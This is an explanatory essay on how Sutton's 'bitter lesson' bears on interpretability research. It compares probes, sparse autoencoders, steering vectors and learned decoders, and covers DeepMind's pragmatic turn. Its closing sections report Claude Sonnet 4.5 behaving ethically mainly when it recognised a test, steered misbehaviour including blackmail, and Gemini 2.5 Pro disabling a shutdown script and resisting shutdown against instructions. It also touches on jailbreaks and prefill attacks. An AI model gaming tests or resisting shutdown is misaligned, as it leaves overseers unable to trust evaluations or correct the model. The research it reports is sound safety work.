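# What the bitter lesson implies for allocating interpretability research effort

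## The bitter lesson and the tools for reading a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Developers design the training process, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in the 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a trained network is computing.

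Interpretability researchers disagree about method. Some take networks apart piece by piece, while others train a second model to describe the first. Their argument often depends on "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay about the history of AI that does not mention interpretability. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), published it in March 2019.

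### Sutton's claim

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", more so than methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. He attributes this to the price of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades (Moore's law is the best-known form of the trend). Most researchers have nevertheless worked as though the amount of computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve performance. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

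He gives four cases. In chess, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of the many researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, with search combined with self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions from the results of games against itself. In the 1970s, DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants using hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that needed much more computation, beat those that built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later relied even more on computation and less on human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed local features,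 but modern networks that learn their own features have displaced all of these.

Sutton concludes from the four cases that two methods, search and learning, seem to scale without limit. Search uses computation to try out possibilities before choosing one, and learning uses it to fit a system to data or experience. He also describes a pattern that he thinks recurs. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying to do. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back by complicating the method in ways that make extra computation harder to use. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, scaling computation through search and learning. Time spent on one approach is also unavailable for the other, and people grow attached to the approach they have invested in. Sutton's argument reflects a view that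 the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so designers should build in methods of discovery rather than what people have already discovered.

### What the essay leaves open

Sutton does not claim that systems can do without human design. He says that modern vision networks keep convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, along with certain invariances. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to the essay about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) summarises the objection he shares with the computer scientist Shimon Whiteson, which is that all of Sutton's examples, including convolution, owe a great deal to human ingenuity. This objection applies to anyone who cites the essay as a case for removing people from the design, but it applies less to Sutton, who wanted people to keep designing the general methods.

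Chess is also a less clear example than Sutton suggests. Michael Nielsen, who calls himself a non-expert outsider, discussed Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, in notes on the essay. He pointed out that it examined roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak, but judged them with about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert chess knowledge. One feature, concerning rooks placed behind certain pawns, was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid. The purer example came two decades later with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue had anyone tried it in 1997.

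That guess concerns the word "ultimately", for which Sutton gives no date. A research group with a five-year budget cannot tell from the essay whether to bet on human knowledge, computation or a mixture. Sutton allows for mixtures, saying that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", but adds that in practice they tend to.

The blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that success is also easy to measure in each of his cases. A game has a winner, and a transcript either matches the speech or does not. When the goal is harder to define, a system that learns from a score may learn to exploit the score. The post also offers a counterexample from chess itself. Stockfish, the leading chess program since 2020, overtook its rival Leela by combining its own carefully engineered search with a neural network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's.

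Finally, all four of Sutton's cases concern systems that perform a task. Tools for understanding an existing system are a different kind of product, and judging whether his pattern extends to them requires some knowledge of how they work.

### Activations, and a question to put to them

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which is updated by each of the model's layers in turn. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta that researchers often use for this work, an activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so a message of 100 tokens produces about 13 million numbers. Reading them one at a time does not help much because, as Sharkey and colleagues report, single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things.

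Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a week of kneeling in a trench with a trowel has ruined their knees, and asks which stretches would help. The user hasn't named a job, but the model may have inferred that they are an archaeologist. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, studies such inferences because several unwanted behaviours, such as flattering users or treating groups differently, can depend on them. One of its datasets, covering 62 occupations, consists of short first-person descriptions that hint at a job without stating it, each followed by a request for a Wikipedia-style information box about the user. The occupation the model fills in is its "revealed belief" about the user.

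A tool that reads the model should return that revealed belief, regardless of the user's actual job. If the user is a plumber and the model treats them as an archaeologist, a good tool returns "archaeologist".

The easiest approach is to ask the model what it thinks the user does. This often worked well in the Transluce tests, but it worked badly on gender in real conversations with the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Free-form answers matched users' self-reported gender 26% of the time and multiple-choice answers 6%, compared with 47% for a tool that read the activations. Choi and colleagues suggest that gender is more controversial for a model to state. A model's account of its own inferences may therefore be least reliable on the subjects where people most want one.

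### Six tools

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and outputs a probability for each of the 62 occupations, usually by computing one weighted sum per occupation. To train it, a researcher needs activations from conversations whose answer is already known. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) used activations recorded from 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users stated their gender, race and class. A person decides which occupations to list, how to label the examples and which layer to read, and the fitting is then automatic.

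Interpreting a probe's score takes more care than producing it. The word "trowel" gives away a good deal to any classifier that sees the text, so a probe may succeed without showing that the model has worked anything out. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each score against a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do from the full input:

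share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.7, a probe that scores 0.6 has achieved half of the possible gain over the floor. Garg applied this kind of floor to four influential probing studies, including one on user demographics. Some of the claims held up, but the text itself largely accounted for others. A probe's score also depends on its training examples. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.99 on such prompts and 0.43 on natural conversations.

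A researcher using a steering vector changes the model's activations and observes what the model does. Commonly, the researcher collects two sets of activations, say from conversations with archaeologists and with accountants, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. This gives a direction v, which is added to the activation h while the model is running: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the model now treats an accountant like an archaeologist, for example by recommending kneepads, the direction has some causal role in how it treats users. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) used steering vectors this way for a closely related property, how expert a model takes its user to be, and confirmed that they altered behaviour in a question-answering task and a hiring task. The method requires human judgement in choosing the contrast,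 the strength and the controls. Holmov and colleagues found that ordinary steering flipped 21% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about a user attribute, while a random vector of the same size flipped 13%. Steering through a compressed user representation that they had trained for the purpose flipped 78%, but it also flipped 37% of answers about attributes they had meant to leave alone.

Both of these tools require someone to think of occupation in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a small two-layer network that learns a dictionary of directions, or features, from millions of unlabelled activations. There are typically many more features than numbers in an activation. The first layer turns an activation into a list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, …, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero. The second layer rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the directions, f₁d₁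 + f₂d₂ + …, and training also penalises the error in the rebuilt version. For the message about the trench, the SAE produces a short list of active features without names. A person or another AI system has to look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and propose, for example, that number 20,417 stands for archaeology. There may be no such feature, as Sharkey and colleagues report that, more often than not, a small set of features for the concept a researcher needs does not exist. The rebuilt activations also lose information. When researchers put a 16-million-feature dictionary's reconstructions into GPT-4, its performance at predicting text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

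A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers start with a model, a behaviour and a set of prompts that produce it, and end with a list of parts and an account of what each contributes. Here, some components might pick up digging vocabulary, others might combine it into an occupation, and others might use the occupation to shape the answer. To test the account, researchers switch parts off, or turn them up, and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Choi and colleagues did a small version of this for users' countries. They ran an automatic search on descriptions that shared a country, then reviewed the resulting neurons by hand and kept 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Turning those neurons up made the model more likely to name the corresponding country. Of the six tools, this one requires the most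 human work, because people must choose the parts, interpret them and design the tests. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another review of the field, calls interpretability a laborious process that needs careful analysis by a human specialist.

An attribution graph narrows the question to one output on one prompt. It is a diagram whose nodes are input tokens, internal features and the model's output, and whose arrows show how much each node is estimated to have contributed to another. For the information box, arrows might run from "trench" and "trowel" to a feature for excavation, then to one for archaeology, and then to the word "archaeologist". The features usually come from a network, related to the sparse autoencoder, that approximates a layer's computation, so the graph describes an approximation of the model and includes its errors. Software computes the arrows, but people still prune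 the graph to a readable size, group and name the features, and check the important arrows by intervening on the real model. A graph for one message does not show that the model handles other archaeologists the same way.

A learned decoder is a language model that takes activations and a question in plain English, such as "What does the model think the user's job is?", and answers in plain English. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) defined this task in *LatentQA* and trained a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers. For the Transluce version, Choi and colleagues started from a copy of the model under study. They fed the copy placeholder tokens, replaced its activations at those positions with the ones they wanted to read, and trained it to give the right answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this needed one GPU and several hundred thousand question-and-answer pairs written by stronger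 language models.

People still have to choose the training data, though they don't have to interpret neurons or name features. That choice affects the results. On the group of attributes that included occupation, a Transluce decoder with no training on some of the related attributes did worse than asking the model directly, while one trained on the more general data of Pan and colleagues came close to a perfect score. People also have to judge the decoder's answers, which can be fluent but wrong. Choi and colleagues checked their decoder's answers by adjusting activations until the answer changed, then seeing whether the model's behaviour changed too. It mostly did when the decoder read every layer, but when the decoder read a single middle layer, it reported a new belief while the model still treated the user much as before.

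## What the lesson is said to imply for interpretability

Researchers draw three conclusions about interpretability from Sutton's essay. One is that improvements to AI systems that come from studying a network's internals will not last, because gains from scale will overtake them. Another is that researchers should train models to interpret other models instead of interpreting them by hand. A third is that developers can use interpretability to control what a model learns without building their own ideas into it. The second bears most directly on how the field should divide its effort, but the other two affect what people expect interpretability to achieve.

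### Whether scale will overtake ideas from interpretability

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) sets out the pessimistic view in order to answer it. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, wrote the essay for a meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. He treats the view as a mixture of two complaints: that engineers make progress by trying things rather than analysing them, and that interpretability has contributed little to recent advances. Sutton's essay seems to explain both, since it implies that any highly customised design derived from interpretability will lose in the end.

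Potts denies that such designs have to be customised, and gives positional encoding as an example. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, compares tokens in parallel, so developers have to add a signal for word order. Early transformers used a separate signal for each absolute position. According to Potts, researchers found the limits of this scheme by studying the transformer and its learned representations, and then found more scalable schemes that helped make today's very long inputs possible. Many of the newer schemes encode the distance between two tokens instead. Potts thinks scaling up absolute encodings would not have been enough.

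The example does show that studying a network can lead to a more general method. A scheme based on distance treats two neighbouring words the same way wherever they occur, much like the convolution that Sutton accepts in vision networks. The example is weaker evidence for any particular interpretability tool, because Potts describes the research as interpretability "in a broad sense" and includes informal, ad hoc analysis in that term. He also cites more specific cases. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, components that continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for a rival type of network.

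Potts is much less confident about safety, where he says he still has no success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, no circuit or probe played a part. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on massive adversarial behavioural testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

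At most, the pessimistic view shows that interpretability is a poor way to make models more capable. It does not count against that investment, because making a model more capable does not reveal whether it is concealing something.

### Using interpretability to direct training

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to build models as well as inspect them. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which Goodfire published in February 2026, chief scientist Thomas McGrath proposes controlling what a model learns from each training example. He calls this "intentional design".

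An ordinary training step computes a gradient, which shows how to change the model's weights so that it does better on an example. The model learns from everything in the example. McGrath imagines training a model on many texts in which it does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The model would get better at arithmetic, but it would also always talk like a pirate.

To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. Suppose that feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ(t) at token t, and that g(t) is the gradient at that token's activation. The average over a text of T tokens is

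sᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ fᵢ(t) (dᵢ · g(t))

This gives a rough estimate of how much the example bears on that feature. Automatically generated labels then show which features concern pirate speech, and a further algorithm removes their share of the update. Deleting those directions from the gradient does not work, because the model learns the same thing another way. McGrath says other algorithms avoid this problem. In the long run, he imagines a language model with a written constitution being used to review every example and determine what the trained model should learn from it.

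McGrath believes that this puts Goodfire "on the right side of the Bitter Lesson". Nobody writes rules of thumb into the model, and the extra computation goes into backpropagation, the general procedure for computing gradients. This is a reasonable reading of Sutton, who objected to building in theories of how to do a task, not to choosing a goal such as plain speech. But the method also depends on dividing the model into meaningful parts, and a missing or mislabelled feature would lead to the wrong correction. Goodfire accepts that its ability to interpret models limits how far intentional design can go. It expects much better returns from scaling this way, but it offers arguments for this rather than measurements at different scales.

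Goodfire also has money at stake. On the same day, it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The announcement presents intentional design as the first pillar of the company's work and describes a platform it uses with customers. It also reports that interpretability-based training halved one language model's hallucinations, or false statements. That result is encouraging, but it comes from the company selling the approach.

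Some safety researchers object to using interpretability in training at all. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argues that training against an interpretability technique eventually ruins it, because the model learns to do the same bad things in ways the tool cannot detect. Choosing among the parts of a gradient, rather than penalising whatever a detector finds, may avoid this, but nobody has settled the question. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research as a normal part of safety work that could be very helpful. One commenter replied that the worry was about selling such methods to frontier companies when the field needs its tools as an independent test.

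McGrath suggests guiding training with tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and testing the result with slower, more expressive ones, such as learned decoders. Developers who followed this plan would need decoders good enough to catch what the first tools missed.

### The case for training an interpreter

Activation Oracles are a family of learned decoders whose developers call their method "the bitter-lesson-pilled approach to interpreting LLM [large language model] activations". They argue that language models became capable through training on every task the models' developers could think of, so a decoder should learn from many different questions about activations. People can then ask it whatever they want to know. They expect the decoder to improve with more data and more varied data.

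*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post of 18 December 2025, extends the idea beyond decoders. Its author, one of the Transluce researchers, proposes three steps. Researchers first choose a task that an AI assistant could do well only by learning something important about a network's internal structure. They then train the assistant on that task with a lot of data, probably until it understands that network better than any person does. Finally, they make it possible to extract what the assistant has learned, either by forcing its answers through a channel that people can read or by rewarding it for explaining itself.

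Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) give examples of suitable tasks in the accompanying paper, *Predictive Concept Decoders*. They trained an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. They also suggest training an agent to switch off the neurons behind a behaviour, given only a description of it. The agent would earn a reward for changing that behaviour, minus a penalty for disturbing others. This training would replace the manual review in Transluce's earlier search for neurons linked to users' countries.

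Put together, these arguments amount to the following:

1. A large network's internals are too complex for people to explain by hand as fast as developers build new networks.
2. Many questions about those internals have answers that a computer can check by running the network.
3. Researchers can turn such questions into training tasks, and an assistant trained on them improves with more data and computation.
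4. An assistant that does well on the tasks has learned something true about the network's internals.
5. People can extract what the assistant has learned and use it.
6. Computation will keep getting cheaper compared with researchers' time.

On this argument, trained assistants will eventually help people understand networks better than manual analysis can, so researchers should shift their effort towards building such assistants.

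The first premise has a lot of support but little measurement behind it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says that automated interpretability in general assumes manual analysis is the bottleneck and automation can speed up discovery. Sutton's view that the contents of minds are endlessly complex also supports the premise, as does a remark by the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, which Nielsen quotes in his notes, that the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Researchers can write down a network's computation exactly, but their knowledge of what most of it means is weak. Nielsen regards the lesson as a heuristic that people should check against evidence in each new area, and in interpretability the later premises most need checking.

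### Four conditions

The first condition for this conclusion is that success can be scored without human labour. If a person has to mark every answer, the supply of people limits training, and cheaper computation does not help much. Predicting a model's behaviour meets this condition, because each prediction can be scored against what the model actually does. Questions about why a model behaved as it did often fail it. When Huang and colleagues asked their assistant why a model had refused harmful requests, it often mentioned legal liability. They acknowledge that they could not easily design an experiment to distinguish a model that cares about safety from one concerned with legal consequences.

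Researchers must also be able to produce large amounts of training data. AlphaZero could generate as much as its developers wanted by playing itself, but Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that this is a poor analogy for language. A model can generate endless new examples of a format such as question and answer, but people have to keep supplying the facts in them. Interpretability is better placed in one respect, because anyone who can run a network can record as many activations and outputs as their budget allows.

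Correct answers about what the activations mean are harder to get. For their questions about users, the Transluce researchers kept only conversations in which the model's answers to several questions were consistent, and treated that consistency as evidence of what the model believed. Correct answers are scarcest for the cases that worry safety researchers most. To train a decoder on hidden goals, researchers would need many networks whose hidden goals they already knew, and they would have to make most of them themselves.

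The argument is also much weaker if trained interpreters stop improving with more computation, as hand-built methods did in Sutton's cases. Huang and colleagues found steady gains with more data, but some of their measures flattened at around 72 to 144 million tokens. They hope that richer training objectives or better designs will overcome this. Even if a decoder keeps improving, human ingenuity is still the limit if the gains come mainly from its developers thinking of new kinds of training question.

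The last condition is that the score measures what researchers want to know. Huang and colleagues write that when an assistant succeeds at a checkable task, "its competence implies understanding", but it may have understood the wrong thing. A decoder, like a probe, could infer "archaeologist" from the words "trench" and "trowel" even if the model had never drawn that conclusion. The decoder would have learned how activations store text, but nothing about the model's beliefs.

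Relying on checkable questions also has a drawback, because a researcher who can check a decoder's answer by running the model can often just run the model instead. A decoder is most valuable when no such check is available, as with a goal that the model shows only in situations nobody has tested. The argument therefore depends on decoders that do well on questions with known answers also doing well on questions without them. A high score on the first kind does not guarantee this, so researchers have to test for it separately.

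### Winning at chess and having reasons to believe

This is also where interpretability differs from Sutton's examples. Sutton recalls that the chess researchers who lost to brute-force search protested that people did not play chess that way. They were right, but it made no difference, because the program was built to win and everyone could see that it had. When a decoder's output indicates that a model has no hidden goal, no equally visible result confirms it, and a safety team needs some reason to believe it before deciding whether to release the model.

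Chess shows that high performance does not automatically give people understanding. AlphaZero played better than any person, but most of its knowledge stayed inside the network until researchers made a separate effort to extract it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its activations for directions associated with particular plans. They kept directions that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They also required each concept to be teachable, meaning that another AI system with no prior knowledge of the concept could learn it and use it to solve a task.

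The researchers then turned the remaining concepts into puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying examples of AlphaZero's choices, the grandmasters found more of its moves than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them. The study is small, with only four players and a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that people can learn from a system that has surpassed them if someone designs a method for teaching them. McGrath co-wrote the study, and Goodfire cites it as an early proof of concept for extracting knowledge from models.

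Proponents of the end-to-end approach respond by making human understanding part of the assistant's training objective. One way to do this is to add a bottleneck that people can read. In the design by Huang and colleagues, one part of the assistant reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, and another part answers questions using only that list. Any information about the activations in the answer must therefore come through a list that a person can inspect. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* concludes from this that sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they are the network's true units.

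Another way is to reward the assistant for helping people understand the network. Researchers could train it to maximise A + λH, where A is its accuracy on the task, H measures how well people answer questions about the network after reading its output, and λ sets how much H counts. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) has a similar aim but gives the job to the model under study, which would keep track of what the user understands and help them understand it better over a conversation. That requires a cooperative model, so it is less suitable for one that researchers suspect of hiding something.

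This reply answers the objection in principle, but makes the four conditions harder to meet together. Measuring H with real people brings back the human labour that training was meant to avoid. The post therefore suggests replacing the person with another language model, and Huang and colleagues call their decoder a "(very rough) proxy for the human". But a list that a language model can interpret may not be clear to a person. When the model inferred that one user was male, the concepts that the assistant relied on included two labelled "Jeff" and "Luis". A person might guess what these labels meant, but only after being told that the question was about gender.

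Researchers can also measure H only on questions whose answers they know. An assistant might score well on those questions and still be persuasive and wrong about a hidden goal. The post's other suggestion, that assistants should make claims that people can test, is more promising here because it gives a safety team something to check in the case it is worried about.

### A dispute with three sides

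The end-to-end post was a response to two others. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued for starting from safety problems and measuring progress on proxy tasks. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of fully understanding how networks work.

The post's author thinks each side is right about something important. Pragmatic researchers are right to ground their work in behaviour and data, and they are closer to solving specific problems, such as models whose stated reasoning does not match their real reasoning. But they pay too little attention to compositionality, the way a network builds complicated computations by combining simpler ones. A probe can detect "archaeologist" without showing how the model combined the trench with the trowel. Ambitious researchers recognise that good explanations must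 use this structure, and they deal more directly with the gap between what a model does internally and what it outputs, but the author says their programme "feels very indirect and potentially impossible".

End-to-end interpretability is supposed to combine the strengths of the ambitious and pragmatic approaches. The assistant has an incentive to understand the whole network, as in ambitious work, and it answers practical questions that people can often check, as in pragmatic work. The author presumes that it would reach complete understanding in the limit of large data and large models but, like Sutton with his "ultimately", doesn't say when.

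The assistant currently uses unordered lists, which also have the fault that the author finds in pragmatic work. For example, a list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" does not show who bit whom. Both the post and the paper propose replacing these lists with more structured representations, such as logical formulas, but this was still a plan when they were published.

The deeper disagreement with the ambitious side is about who has to understand the network. Gao wants people to understand it, while the end-to-end programme has an assistant understand all of it and pass on the parts people ask about. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system, because such systems absorb so much detail about the world. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the benefit would be large enough to justify trying. He adds that researchers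 could still learn how to approach larger models from methods that work only on small ones.

The end-to-end programme disagrees less with pragmatic interpretability. A pragmatic researcher can use a learned decoder whenever it beats a probe or simply asking the model, and end-to-end training requires the pragmatists' measurable tasks. But when a simpler tool works better today, a pragmatist would use it and move on to the next problem, while someone persuaded by the bitter lesson would keep training the decoder, expecting it to overtake the simpler tool later.

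## Google DeepMind's move from sparse autoencoders to task-driven research

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping they would turn any activation into something people could read. The team judged an SAE by how accurately it reconstructed activations and how few features it needed to do so. Its SAEs improved on these measures, but the team could not tell how useful the improvement was. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody expected one, and nobody knew how much error a safety researcher could tolerate. The team therefore tested SAEs on a practical task that it could describe without mentioning interpretability, and compared them with a tool that required far fewer resources.

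### The probing experiment

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. The task was to recognise prompts in which a user wants to do harm, including harmful requests that came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's refusals.

The researchers read activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and trained their probes on 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. Some harmful prompts had jailbreaks added. Other prompts paired harmful text with an innocent request about it, such as counting its words. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training data.

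The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on these unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation h, while a sparse probe can use only a small set S of k SAE features, with strengths fᵢ:

linear probe: score = b + w · h

sparse probe: score = b + Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ, summing only over the k features in S

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the features correspond to the concepts the model uses, a probe limited to a few features should have less opportunity to learn accidental differences between the training datasets.

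The linear probe was almost perfect. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. Sparse probes with about 20 features fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had seen too little conversation, so they trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. The AUROC of these probes was almost the same as the ordinary probe's on familiar prompts but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the SAEs had discarded information that the ordinary probe was using.

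SAEs did help the team clean up its data. In an early version of the experiment, only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The researchers removed this difference and others like it, so the linear probe also trained on better data. The comparison therefore slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

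Simpler tools may also be able to do this job. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that methods without SAEs did about as well at identifying accidental correlations and poor-quality data. They reported in an accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that SAE probes did not consistently beat other probes even in difficult conditions, and warned that reconstruction error might be a poor guide to usefulness. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and the DeepMind experiment, so the two are not fully independent. But other groups had also reported disappointing results using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. A team at Anthropic, however, found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse.

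The reason the SAEs lost is less clear. They may have failed to learn the right concepts, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts that the model uses. One commenter on the post argued that the test was unfair because a linear probe learns whatever the people labelling the data meant by harm, while an SAE might have found the model's own, slightly different concept of it. To understand the model, researchers would want its own concepts, including any mistakes, such as classifying a plumber as an archaeologist. The commenter suggested predicting instead whether the model would refuse.

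Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in the same discussion that internal tools are most valuable when nobody can collect labelled examples of what they want to find. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the user believes. These are the same in many conversations, so it may be difficult to build a dataset that separates them. A linear probe needs such a dataset, so its near-perfect score on harmful prompts does not show which tool would work here. Marks acknowledged that a simple method had also done well on the task he and his colleagues used to demonstrate this advantage.

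Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, given how unlikely it now seemed that SAEs would transform interpretability. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and thought future work should study why SAEs fail on practical tasks rather than try to improve reconstruction scores.

### Choosing a task before a method

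In December 2025 the team turned this experience into general advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A researcher starts with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested. Researchers cannot yet measure progress on future models, so they choose a proxy task on a current one. For this goal, the task could be to find a model that acts differently when tested and try to stop it from doing so.

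The team suggests checking a proxy task by asking whether success at it would make the researcher believe they were closer to the North Star. Lower reconstruction error fails this check because the team could not connect it to any such goal. A proxy can also stop being useful once researchers optimise for it too hard. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test set but miss any deception the model does not announce.

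For projects that start from curiosity instead of a task, the team recommends choosing a setting that resembles future systems in important ways and exploring it for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. The researcher then looks for a task that would show whether the findings are real. If the researcher finds none, the team allows one extension with a deadline, then advises moving on.

For example, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, in a project the team supervised, studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They found that a reasoning model's predictions differed most from those of its base model at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders its approach. When they let the base model continue from "Wait", it was fairly good at reconsidering. They guessed that the base model already had this ability but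 didn't use it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when the base model should reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team's other main recommendation is "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first. These include changing the prompt, steering, training a probe, and reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Another is the prefill attack, in which a researcher writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. More complicated methods are worth developing when the simple ones fail. The team would welcome a complex method, including one from ambitious interpretability, if it demonstrably did better on an important task.

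### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's leading example comes from Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey's group studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic could therefore no longer use its tests to tell how the model would behave elsewhere.

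Lindsey's group responded with a steering vector. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post came out, Nanda says they made it from two prompts, along the lines of "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted the vector from Sonnet's activations, the model showed misaligned behavior about 8% of the time. SAEs did not beat the vector from a single pair of prompts, though the DeepMind team would once have expected them to make this easier. Nanda added, more bluntly than the post, that attempts at near-complete understanding had been basically useless here.

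Most of the easy ways to make the test data more realistic were ruled out because the model could detect text written by a language model.

Subtracting the vector might have caused some of the misbehaviour behind the 8% figure, rather than just revealing it, if the vector also contained concepts related to misalignment. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but says that researchers must check for it. Several other vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making it any more willing to commit blackmail in a test scenario, so the result depends partly on which vector researchers choose. The 8% figure is still a good reason to distrust the 0% figure, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often Sonnet would misbehave in real use.

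A model organism gives stronger evidence, because its developers know the right answer. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied evaluation awareness in a model they had trained further. They calculated their steering vector from the model before that training, so the vector could not simply have picked up the behaviour they added. Their results suggest that steering can make safety tests more reliable. However, evaluators should not assume that models always behave better when they notice a test. The Google DeepMind team's list of posts, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, includes one from June 2026 titled "Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware".

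### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

The second example needed no access to activations. The DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a command-line environment, where it ran the command next_task to get each one. The model learned that if it ran the command again, the system would shut down before it could finish all the problems. The shutdown script was also in the environment, and the model sometimes disabled it. It occasionally resisted shutdown even when instructed to allow it.

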